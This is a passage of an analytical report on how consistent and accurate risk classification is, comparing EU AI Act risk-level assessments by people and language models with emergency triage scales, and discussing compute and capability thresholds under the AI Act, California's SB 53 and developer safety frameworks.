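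The tree most clearly affected speed, making people who did not know the AI Act faster at classifying cases and those who knew it slower.

The result is also hard to apply to the current law. The 2021 proposal made every use listed in Annex III high-risk and had no equivalent of the Article 6(3) exemption. Participants therefore never had to decide whether a system "materially influences" a decision, which is probably one of the hardest questions in the final text.

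### Company systems under the draft and the final law

Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how common borderline systems are among real products. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to find out in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It classified 106 AI systems from a public library of business uses under the drafts of the Act then in negotiation. It judged 19 (18%) to be high-risk, 44 (42%) low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It could not clearly classify the other 42 (40%).

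The unclear systems were concentrated in certain departments. In accounting and finance, seven of ten systems were unclear, while in human resources nine of ten were high-risk, and in marketing and sales 13 of 14 were low-risk. The overall high-risk share could be from 18%, if none of the unclear systems are high-risk, to 58%, if all of them are. The Commission had expected 5 to 15%.

The 40% of systems that appliedAI found unclear reflects one organisation's doubts, though it is often read as a measure of disagreement. appliedAI listed "Do different people agree with each other?" among the questions it wanted the EU institutions to consider. It also reports that, in its discussions with those institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to fall into the lower level, so officials might have agreed on many of them. appliedAI also had some reason to look for ambiguity, because it wanted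 clearer and lighter rules for business.

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied the final law, before its 2026 amendment. The researchers built an online questionnaire that follows the Act's classification rules and gave it to 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used it on a real AI project of their own while the researchers watched. The other 67 used it alone, and the software recorded how long they took and which help pages they opened.

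Twenty-one of those 67 said that some questions were difficult. Nine of the 21 named the question about the product-safety route, which draws on 20 other EU laws. Five of the ten observed users who answered a follow-up survey said they felt confident using the tool without help.

The researchers measured neither accuracy nor agreement. They did not score the answers against a reference standard, and participants classified their own systems, so there were no shared cases to compare. The 21 people who reported difficulty may not be the ones who made mistakes. In the observed sessions, some participants misread a term and reached a wrong level, and someone who confidently misreads a question would not report difficulty. The share of wrong answers could therefore be higher or lower than 21 in 67.

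### Legal experts reading the same documents

Better-trained raters might agree more. The nearest evidence comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), in which six lawyers, law graduates and law students judged compliance with the final AI Act. This is a different task from choosing a risk level, since all the systems were high-risk by design. The team used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems. Three of the six participants read each excerpt and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the system complied with a given article.

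Alpha was 0.651, higher than any value in the Delft experiment but below the 0.67 minimum. For one credit-scoring system, one expert rated compliance very unlikely (1) and the other two rated it very likely (5).

Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts. One rated systems 0.92 points below the group on average, and the other 0.60 points above it. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. In the ambulance study, by contrast, nurses' general strictness explained little. Personal strictness probably affects ratings on a five-point likelihood scale more than it affects choices among named levels. If the same happens with risk questionnaires, both rewriting the questions and training assessors on shared examples would help.

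The more recent *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) comes closer to a proper test of agreement on risk levels. It evaluates a software tool that reads a product's documentation and proposes a classification. The researchers started with 128 public code repositories and tested two real systems, one of which ranks CVs for recruiters. Experts judged each system's risk level independently, and the researchers did not reconcile the answers because they treated agreement as a result. This design is suitable for measuring agreement, but two systems are far too few for a reliable estimate.

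### Language models as classifiers

A company with hundreds of AI systems may prefer to have a language model classify them. Several studies have compared models' answers with human labels, and the headline figures are much better than those for people.

In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a model classified 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices under the AI Act. Its answers matched those of two of the researchers in 85% of cases. The model labelled the remaining 15%, or about 21 uses, low-risk, while the researchers considered them all high-risk. The researchers labelled 80 uses high-risk in total, so the model missed about a quarter of them. An outside compliance expert confirmed the errors but examined only the disagreements, so any mistakes the model and the researchers shared would have gone unnoticed.

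*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2025) reports 90% agreement between human raters and a model on the risk levels of 138 uses of facial recognition. The 14 disagreements had a common pattern, in which the human raters said the description lacked enough information to assign a level and the model answered "low risk".

One reason may be that researchers have told models to fill in missing details. *ExploreGen* (2024), which supplied the prompts that Bogucka and colleagues used to generate their list of uses, instructs a model to expand a brief description of a use into a description of a hypothetical system before classifying it. The risk level then depends partly on details the model invented. A questionnaire for people can avoid this by offering "not enough information" as an answer, and a prompt for a model could do the same.

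Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a small open model that could search the Act's articles on 339 invented scenarios. In the table below, precision is the share of the model's answers at a given risk level that were correct. Recall is the share of scenarios at that level that the model classified correctly, which for high-risk cases is the same as sensitivity. F1 combines precision and recall.

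| Level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and seems to have put most of the others in the limited level. It tended to over-classify, the opposite of the error in the two earlier studies. The prompt's instruction to consider privacy, civil liberties and potential misuse may have contributed, because the legal level depends mainly on whether the intended use is on a list.

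The labels are a bigger problem than the model. The researchers had another language model write each scenario to illustrate a given risk level, then treated that level as the correct answer. Legal experts have not yet checked the labels, some of which look doubtful. For example, the researchers concede that one scenario in the high-risk set, a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, might be a prohibited practice. They also define limited risk partly by Article 10, which in the Act applies to high-risk systems.

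Scenarios written to instructions are also likely to be easy to classify. The instructions for the prohibited set required every scenario to "clearly violate" one of the bans, which rules out borderline cases. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) used different test cases and reports that every model, including models larger than the one Davvetas and colleagues used, scored below 80% on the Act's chapter on prohibited practices.

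*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) has a similar weakness. Because the researchers lacked court cases, they went through the possible answers in an online compliance checker and had a language model write a story to fit each chain of answers. A model that does well on these cases can recover the checker's reasoning from a text written to match it. A real provider's description may leave out relevant facts or present them favourably.

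Marino and colleagues avoided this problem by using human ratings as the standard. The best of the ten models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a weighted kappa of 0.863 against the median of the three experts. The experts' agreement with each other was lower, at 0.651, but this does not show that the model matched them better than they matched each other. The kappa uses quadratic weights, which penalise small disagreements lightly, and the median reduces the effect of any one expert's unusual ratings. The weakest model, o3 mini, gave a more favourable rating than the median expert in 54% of cases and a less favourable one in 2%.

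Newer models are much stronger than most of those in these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model can do now. Specialised products are not necessarily better than general-purpose ones. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems on 110 open-ended questions covering the whole AI Act, some of which required classifying a system. Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently did better than the general-purpose systems.

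In the harder version of their test, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, and only the answer given after this objection counted. This is useful for testing classification because a provider who hopes for a low risk level has a reason to argue with the assistant.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The studies point to several causes, which call for different remedies.

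CSET's respondents complained most often that the definitions were unclear. Under the AI Act, the term "safety component" caused the most trouble. appliedAI could not tell whether it covers software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, since such software is often not part of the machine. It was also unsure whether the term covers safety-critical software when a backup would prevent harm if the software failed. Schnitzer and colleagues found that the term has a different meaning in EU machinery law, so an engineer who knows that law may misapply the AI Act without noticing. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the definition after both studies had collected their data, and may have removed some of these doubts.

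Other terms are also open to interpretation. For employment uses, appliedAI asked how allocating a task differs from recommending one. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), applying the exemption for listed uses means assessing the concrete probability that a system will cause significant harm. Two careful people who know the same facts and definition can still estimate that probability differently.

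**Thin descriptions.** One of the Delft cases reads, in full, "AI systems for automatic transcription or enhancement of speech". The researchers thought it could be either high or minimal risk. The description fits both a tool that transcribes office meetings and one that prepares recordings for a criminal trial, so each participant had to imagine one or the other. In *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Hanif (2023) identifies limited context and unclear terms as the main difficulties in the non-obvious cases.

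When a description gives little detail, people may also fall back on what they have heard about the technology. CSET's face-photograph system only scores image quality, which developers use to judge how reliable an image is. Even so, 64% of respondents said it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suggests that they were thinking of the public debate about facial recognition.

**Unsettled purposes.** A longer description does not help if nobody has decided what the system is for. Schnitzer and colleagues found that participants struggled to classify systems that were still in development or had many functions. An assistant that answers questions about company documents may be minimal-risk today and high-risk once a manager uses it to compare employees. Two people who classify it differently may each be right about the use they have in mind. The researchers recommend starting the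 questionnaire with questions about the system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight. The answers need not affect the risk level, but answering them makes people settle on one use before they classify the system.

When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. One project in the study analyses live video from trains to detect fights. An operator could conceivably adapt it to follow particular passengers, but that is not its purpose. A participant who answers with that possibility in mind will choose too high a risk level. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of the Act, whose list of prohibited practices describes actions and their effects, while the high-risk rules describe types of system. Rewording the question could correct this without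 changing the law.

Participants in the same study opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other kind of help, and links to the text of the law were the least useful. The researchers recommend an official catalogue of classified systems that explains each step of the reasoning. Such a catalogue would probably help with undefined terms, but its effect on agreement is untested. The software recorded who opened the examples, but participants did not classify the same systems, so the study could not show whether people who had read the examples would choose the same risk level.

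## Accuracy: whether the assigned level matches the real urgency or risk

People can agree closely on a risk level and still get it wrong. In one test, 87 nurses from Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, all trained in the Emergency Severity Index, classified standard practice cases that a US government health agency had published with an answer key. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, high enough for cautious conclusions, but they matched the key on only 59.2% of the cases. An alpha that high suggests that many of the nurses who were wrong chose the same wrong level, or wrong levels close together.

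The nurses matched the answer key in 76.4% of medium-urgency cases, but in only 54% of the least urgent cases and 44.1% of the most urgent, possibly because nurses who are unsure choose a level near the middle. More experienced nurses were no more accurate, and accuracy did not differ between the three countries. The nurses were less accurate for children (46.9%) than for adults (66.2%).

An answer key shows whether a nurse has applied the ESI's rules correctly, but researchers need outcome records from real patients to find out whether the levels identify those in danger.

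### Five million visits in California

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in one Californian health system between 2016 and 2020. There were too many charts to review by hand, so five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply to electronic records.

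They first sorted treatments and other events into four grades of seriousness. The top grade included death in the department and lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival. The second included lifesaving treatment later in the visit and certain drugs for serious conditions. The computer then compared what happened to each patient with the level the nurse had chosen.

| Level the nurse chose | Too low if the patient then had | Too high if the patient then had |
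|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no higher level exists) | fewer than two types of resource and no event in the top two grades |
| 2 | an event in the top grade | fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | an event in the top two grades | fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | two or more types of resource, an event in any grade, or admission to hospital | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, an event in any grade, or admission to hospital | (no lower level exists) |

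To check the rules, pairs of the eight clinicians who wrote them reviewed 200 random charts without seeing the computer's classification. They agreed with it 96% of the time, though people who had not written the rules might have agreed less.

By these rules, nurses chose the right level in about 68% of visits, too high a level in 28.9%, and too low a level in 3.3%. But they gave level 1 or 2 to only 66% of critically ill patients, defined as those who had an event in the top two grades.

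The overtriage figure is probably too high. Stitches and specialist consultations normally count as resources in the ESI, but the rules left them out because the records did not consistently show them. A patient with a cut who correctly received level 4 and went home with stitches would count as overtriaged. The rules also rely on hindsight for level 2. A nurse who suspects an ectopic pregnancy should choose level 2, even if a single test later rules it out, but the rules would count that choice as overtriage. Sax and colleagues also report a narrower measure, which found that 7% of visits involved patients at level 2 or 3 who needed no resources.

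Some of the undertriage is debatable too. In about 24,000 visits, the rules changed level 3 to level 2 because the patient had received one of the listed drugs. In half of those visits, the drug was concentrated glucose, the treatment for low blood sugar. Some of these patients may have looked well on arrival and worsened while waiting, and the records cannot fully separate them from patients the nurse misjudged.

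### How 3.3% and one-third describe the same visits

The 3.3% undertriage rate is a share of all visits, most of which were by people who were never critically ill, while the one-third miss rate is a share of the critically ill only.

The published sensitivity and specificity imply that about 165,000 of the 5.3 million visits, or 3%, were by critically ill patients. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to about 109,000 of these patients and a lower level to about 56,000, who were 34% of the critically ill but only 1% of all visits. The rest of the 3.3% is mostly milder errors, such as level 4 for a patient who turned out to need both a blood test and an X-ray.

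A low undertriage rate is therefore weak evidence of safety when few patients are critically ill. If the nurses had put every patient at level 3, the undertriage rate under the same rules would have been about 3%, no worse than the real one, but sensitivity would have been zero. Likewise, if 5% of a company's AI systems are truly high-risk, a questionnaire that classifies no system as high-risk under-classifies only 5% of them.

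The two ways of counting can rank groups of patients differently. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, studied 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital, counting patients as critical if they died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses gave level 3 or lower to 11.1% of the critical patients aged 80 and over, and to 14.0% of those under 65. By that measure, the ESI is slightly safer for older patients. But the older group had 1.42 such misses per 100 visits, compared with 0.55 for the younger group, because older patients were critically ill about three times as often.

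Averages also don't show how much hospitals within a group differ. In California, the undertriage rate was three times as high at some hospitals as at others. After adjustment for age, vital signs and other factors, nurses were 18% more likely to undertriage Black patients than white patients, and 30% more likely to undertriage people who took insulin or a similar diabetes drug than those who did not.

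### Results from other hospitals and scales

*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies with about 511,000 patients. Most studies treated level 1 or 2 as a warning and measured how often it preceded a bad outcome. For death soon after the visit, the pooled sensitivity was 82% and the specificity 70%. For admission to intensive care, both were about 82%.

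Wandl and colleagues call this accuracy moderate to high. They add that missing one critical patient in five would be unacceptable if triage were the only check, but that doctors and nurses examine the patient again later. An AI system that its own provider has classified as low-risk may never be checked again.

The pooled sensitivity of 82% is well above the 66% in California, and much of the gap comes from the definition of critical illness. Sax and colleagues counted patients who needed certain drugs as critically ill, though many of them neither died nor went to intensive care. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to 86% of the patients with an event in the top grade. Boston nurses did about as well, with a sensitivity of 86% for patients under 65.

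The Boston nurses also assigned urgent levels more often, giving level 1 or 2 to 39% of all patients, compared with 18% in California. Doing this catches more critical patients but also raises more false alarms. Specificity was 83% in California, while in Boston it was 69% for patients under 65 and 49% for those aged 80 and over.

The pooled sensitivity and specificity also average very different results. In the studies that measured death, sensitivity ranged from 46% to 100% and specificity from 19% to 90%. In an earlier review, *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019) found that results differed so much between studies that they chose not to calculate an average. They reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage scales, and 25 of those scales had only one published evaluation. For the ESI and the Manchester scale, sensitivity for intensive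 care ranged from 58% to 88% in adults. In studies of the three most-studied scales, nurses had assigned a low urgency level to between 64% and 98% of the adults who were later sent home. Results varied widely within each scale, and no scale was clearly better than the others.

Of the 66 studies, 67% had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Sometimes one nurse applied two scales to the same patient, which makes the scales look more alike than they are. In other studies, the researchers who looked up patients' outcomes already knew their triage levels, or much of the data was missing. Wandl and colleagues judged the 27 studies they reviewed to be better, but still found a high risk of bias in how 12 of them selected patients. All but three of the 27 came from academic hospitals, so the pooled result may not hold for community hospitals.

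### Why the answer depends on the reference standard

A patient's urgency is the amount of harm that waiting would do. Nobody can observe this directly, because each patient either waits or does not, so researchers use substitutes. The most common was admission to hospital, used in 47 of the 66 studies, followed by time spent in the department (27). Thirteen studies used intensive care, twelve used death in the department and nine used expert opinion. Most studies used more than one substitute.

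Death and admission show how ill a patient is, which is different from how soon the patient needs help. *Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores for emergency department triage* (Schinkel, Bergsma and colleagues, 2022) mentions acute glaucoma, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, and compartment syndrome, in which swelling cuts off a muscle's blood supply. Both need quick treatment to save the eye or the limb, even if the patient's vital signs are normal. Conversely, someone with advanced cancer may die within a month of a visit even if waiting two hours at that visit made no difference.

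The standard used to judge accuracy, such as deaths or an expert's judgement, can determine which instrument looks better. Schinkel and colleagues used 12,317 visits to an Amsterdam hospital to compare the Dutch triage scale, which is based on patients' complaints, with an early warning score, which mostly adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Given a random patient who died within 30 days and a random one who survived, the early warning score ranks the one who died as more urgent about 70% of the time and the triage scale about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that early warning scores could replace triage scales, but note that these scores are designed to predict outcomes like death and might do less well against an expert's judgement of urgency. A hospital that switched because of this result could become better at spotting patients who will die but worse at spotting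 urgent conditions that are rarely fatal, such as acute glaucoma.

The substitute must also fit the cut-off. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* recommends choosing cut-offs to suit the outcome, because different outcomes imply different degrees of urgency. Many level 3 patients are rightly admitted to hospital, so a study that treats every admission as proof of high urgency will count them as patients whose urgency was underestimated.

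Experts can judge urgency by more than whether a patient died or was admitted. For *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, a study of 288,663 patients at three hospitals, Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues (2017) asked six specialists to design a standard for urgency. The panel classed adults as highly urgent if they had badly abnormal vital signs, responded only to pain or not at all, had emergency surgery within four hours, entered intensive or high care, or died in the department. The table gives the Manchester scale's sensitivity for adults against this standard and a simpler one.

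| Hospital | Against death or intensive care | Against the panel's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus MC, Rotterdam | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Maasstad, Rotterdam | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Fernando Fonseca, Lisbon | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Nurses at the different hospitals appear similarly accurate when judged by whether patients died or needed intensive care. By the panel's standard, nurses at Erasmus MC appear to miss more than half of the urgent adults, while those in Lisbon appear to miss about one in eight. However, the Lisbon data did not include high-care admissions or emergency surgery, so patients who were urgent only for those reasons could not be counted as missed. The Lisbon hospital may have had the best result partly because its records were the least complete.

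Measured error rates can be much higher when the standard is a single doctor's opinion rather than rules applied to records. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used a physician's verdict as the standard for 1,505 children. Nurses recognised 48 of the 129 children the physician put at level 2. The article reports that nurses undertriaged 34.5% of the children, although the figures in its results table add up to 27%. Either figure is at least eight times the Californian 3.3%. Children are harder to triage, but the standard also matters. The most common error was choosing level 4 for a child the physician put at level 3, and two clinicians can easily disagree about that.

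**The level can change the outcome.** A patient whom the nurse puts at level 1 sees a doctor at once and may survive as a result, and a study that counts deaths will then treat the level as a false alarm. Counting intensive care as a bad outcome creates the opposite problem. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, which deals with Covid-19, warns that this gives a high risk both to patients who are about to die and to those whom doctors had already given priority. The Californian rules can cause a similar distortion because the top grade generally requires treatment within an hour of arrival. If a level 2 patient needed a ventilator immediately but received it after 70 minutes, the computer would count level 2 as correct.

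### What could serve as the standard for AI systems

The true risk of an AI system is just as hard to observe, and each available substitute has its own defect.

A ruling by a regulator or court has the most legal authority, but none exists yet under Article 6. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the European Commission's guidelines, so the worked examples in the Commission's draft are the closest substitute for now. But questionnaire writers will have read those examples, so testing a questionnaire on them will make it look more accurate than it is. Once rulings arrive, they will mostly concern systems that somebody complained about or disputed, and are unlikely to cover systems that everyone wrongly considers harmless.

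An expert panel can start now and cover many more systems. Schinkel and colleagues think panels may come closest to true urgency in triage, but they take a lot of work and cannot cover the full range of cases. A further problem for AI is that experts disagree with each other, as the compliance ratings in *AIReg-Bench* showed. Researchers can merge three opinions into a single verdict, but if the experts are divided, the verdict may depend on who was on the panel. If the panel reads only the provider's description, the test shows whether a quick reading matches a careful reading of the same text, and both could be wrong about the product.

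A later full assessment can use much more information, including test results, the training data and interviews with the people who use the system. Its main weakness is that organisations usually assess only the systems that the quick questionnaire has flagged. In the earlier example, a questionnaire flags 23 of 100 hiring tools, 15 of them correctly, and misses five. If assessors examine only those 23, they will find the eight false alarms but not the five misses, so they cannot calculate the questionnaire's sensitivity. Assessors who know that a tool was labelled "high-risk" may also be inclined to confirm the label. The system may also have changed since the questionnaire was completed. The standard in *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* has a similar flaw, because it relied partly on findings from the end of the visit, when a child's condition could have changed.

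Recorded incidents come closest to measuring harm itself, but serious incidents may be too rare for comparing instruments. In the triage studies that Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed, about 0.2% of adults died in the emergency department, too few to compare scales. Many harms also go unrecorded. For example, an applicant whom a ranking tool unfairly places sixtieth will probably never find out. A mostly harmless product with millions of users may accumulate more reports than a dangerous one with a few hundred. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so systems classified as high-risk may have more recorded incidents for that reason alone.

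### Safeguards that prevent the confirming harm

A high level is supposed to lead to safeguards, and effective safeguards prevent the harm that would have shown the level was right. Suppose that without safeguards, 20 of every 100 systems rated high would harm someone within a year, compared with 5 of every 100 rated low. The questionnaire has separated them well. But if safeguards for the high level prevent three-quarters of the harm there, the recorded rate will be 5 in 100 for both groups, and the questionnaire will look useless. If a government dropped the questionnaire and its safeguards for that reason, the rate among systems it had rated high would rise to 20 in 100.

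Medical researchers have studied this problem with models that predict a patient's risk if untreated. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) simulated patients whose true risks were known. In the main scenario, half of the patients received a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome, and those at higher risk were more likely to receive it. When the analysis ignored the treatment, a sound model seemed to overestimate risk and to be worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients than it was.

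One remedy is to study only the untreated patients and give more weight to those who resemble the treated ones. This gave correct results when treatment depended only moderately on risk. It can fail when a guideline requires treatment for everyone above a certain risk, because no untreated high-risk patients are left to study. The AI Act will create the same problem by requiring safeguards for every high-risk system. These requirements don't apply until December 2027, so incidents before then may be better evidence of the underlying risk than later ones, although some providers have already added safeguards voluntarily.

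### The legally correct level and the real risk

Rulings mainly establish which level the law assigns to a system, while incidents give evidence of how dangerous it is. Experts and full assessments can address either question, so researchers need to specify which one they want answered. The accuracy figures for people and language models classifying systems under the AI Act measure only how well their classifications match the legal categories.

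The 2026 amendment shows that a system's legal level can change while its real risk stays the same. It took machinery and its AI safety components out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the EU's machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift truck with AI that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes. A questionnaire that sends the forklift's provider to the AI Act's high-risk rules was correct before the amendment but is now wrong, and an answer key based on the old text is out of date, even though the forklift is as likely to hit someone as before. Ståhl and Romani oppose the change, while its defenders can answer that machinery law still applies to the truck.

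The law can also set a level above the real risk. The profiling rule, for example, applies even if a provider could show that its system poses no significant danger. Legislators write rules like this because a company can check a list more easily than it can estimate a probability of harm. But systems at the same legal level may then differ greatly in risk.

A triage level can misstate a patient's risk even when the nurse follows the rules. In Nguyen's data, about 0.9% of level 3 patients under 65 died or needed intensive care within a day, compared with about 3.3% of level 3 patients aged 80 and over. The nurses may have applied the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) correctly to both groups, because its decision points give no extra weight to old age. A change to the scale might remove such a difference, but more training in using it would not.

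An AI questionnaire that follows the law can apply the legal definition of high-risk accurately and still miss many dangerous systems. Suppose that 100 systems on the market are dangerous and the legal definition covers 70 of them. A questionnaire that detects 90% of those 70 will flag 63 dangerous systems, plus any of the other 30 it flags by mistake. Its sensitivity is 90% against the law but may be as low as 63% against real danger. Better questions could catch the seven systems it missed, but the other 30 will stay outside the high-risk level until legislators change the definition.

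## Capability and compute thresholds as risk classifications

A use-case questionnaire works poorly for a general-purpose model, because one customer may use the model to draft emails and another to screen job applicants. Regulators and developers therefore classify these models by the amount of computation used in training or by a test score. These measures look more objective than a lawyer's reading of "materially influence". Two people with the same records should nearly always agree on the number, but they can still assign the model the wrong risk level.

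### How the EU and California count computation

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to build a model. For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25.

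In the EU, those extra tokens would change the model's legal status. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties already apply, unlike those for high-risk uses. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

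California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its cut-off ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU cut-off creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider above it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The danger-zone vital signs in the Emergency Severity Index work similarly, since the nurse must reconsider the level but need not change it. California's definition allows no such discretion, so a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

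The two laws also have different rules for counting computation. The EU total includes computation spent on generating synthetic training data, while California's definition lists the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on text generated by a large one, the EU count may be much higher than the Californian one.

Legislators care about training computation because it is a proxy for capability. European Parliament Research describes the AI Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", although the only number in Article 51 is an amount of computation. The proxy is practical because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. It works only as long as models trained with more computation are also more capable.

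### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Recent evidence from Anthropic weakens the link between training compute and capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

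In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), for example, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, for which the formula gives 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's cut-off. Nesov now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter may be closer, which gives about 7 × 10^25, below the cut-off. Outsiders can't observe either number, so a regulator who suspects that a developer has under-reported its computation can't check the figure from public information.

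Kaplan's statement is limited evidence of misclassification. Nesov points out that it covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. The models below that number may also exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. And if even one Anthropic model exceeded California's cut-off, the company remains a frontier developer with its own duties. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a frontier model, so a developer could advance the frontier with a model that requires no report.

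The link has weakened mainly because developers have learned to get more from each operation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks how better algorithms, data and training techniques reduce the computation needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 about fifteen months from now.

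The count also depends on how the chips store numbers. Chips usually perform twice as many operations per second with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips. Neither law adjusts for this, so the same chips running for the same time could produce a total above or below a cut-off, depending on the number format.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss is better. Unlike training compute, loss already reflects better algorithms and data. However, it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

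Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have put GPT-4.5 at a higher risk level than the more capable o3. The scores come from different test configurations, so small gaps may mean little, but a 12-point gap is hard to dismiss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own alignment risks.

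The evidence for 2026 is harder to interpret. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of the year than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities have not accelerated correspondingly. Either reductions in loss now improve capabilities less than they used to, or the tests miss some of the improvement.

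Regulators need some way to decide which of the many thousands of models to examine closely, and computation is easy to record and hard to dispute. A compute threshold can work for this purpose if it is low enough to include nearly all the dangerous models and a proper test follows. The EU's rule is better suited to this than California's because its threshold is lower and the Commission can add models that fall below it.

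### From test results to a capability level

In their safety frameworks, developers try to measure capability directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, a developer states in advance which abilities would create intolerable risk without safeguards, then tests each new model for them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each type of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, the lower for help with known kinds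 of weapon and the higher for novel weapons.

These thresholds are descriptions in words, while a test produces a number. Somebody has to decide what score on which test amounts to "many hardened systems", and the developer usually makes that decision about its own model. The resulting level can be wrong for four reasons:

- **Poor proxy:** the test measures something other than the ability in the threshold, as when a written exam stands in for laboratory skill.
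- **Sampling error:** the test has too few tasks to show which side of the cut-off the model is on.
- **Incomplete elicitation:** the evaluators do not draw out everything the model can do.
- **No link to harm:** the ability is real, but conditions outside the test, such as alert defenders, prevent it from doing much damage.

Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces only sampling error. A developer that triples the length of a written exam will know the model's exam score more precisely but learn nothing new about how useful the model is in a laboratory.

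### A score of 48 out of 100

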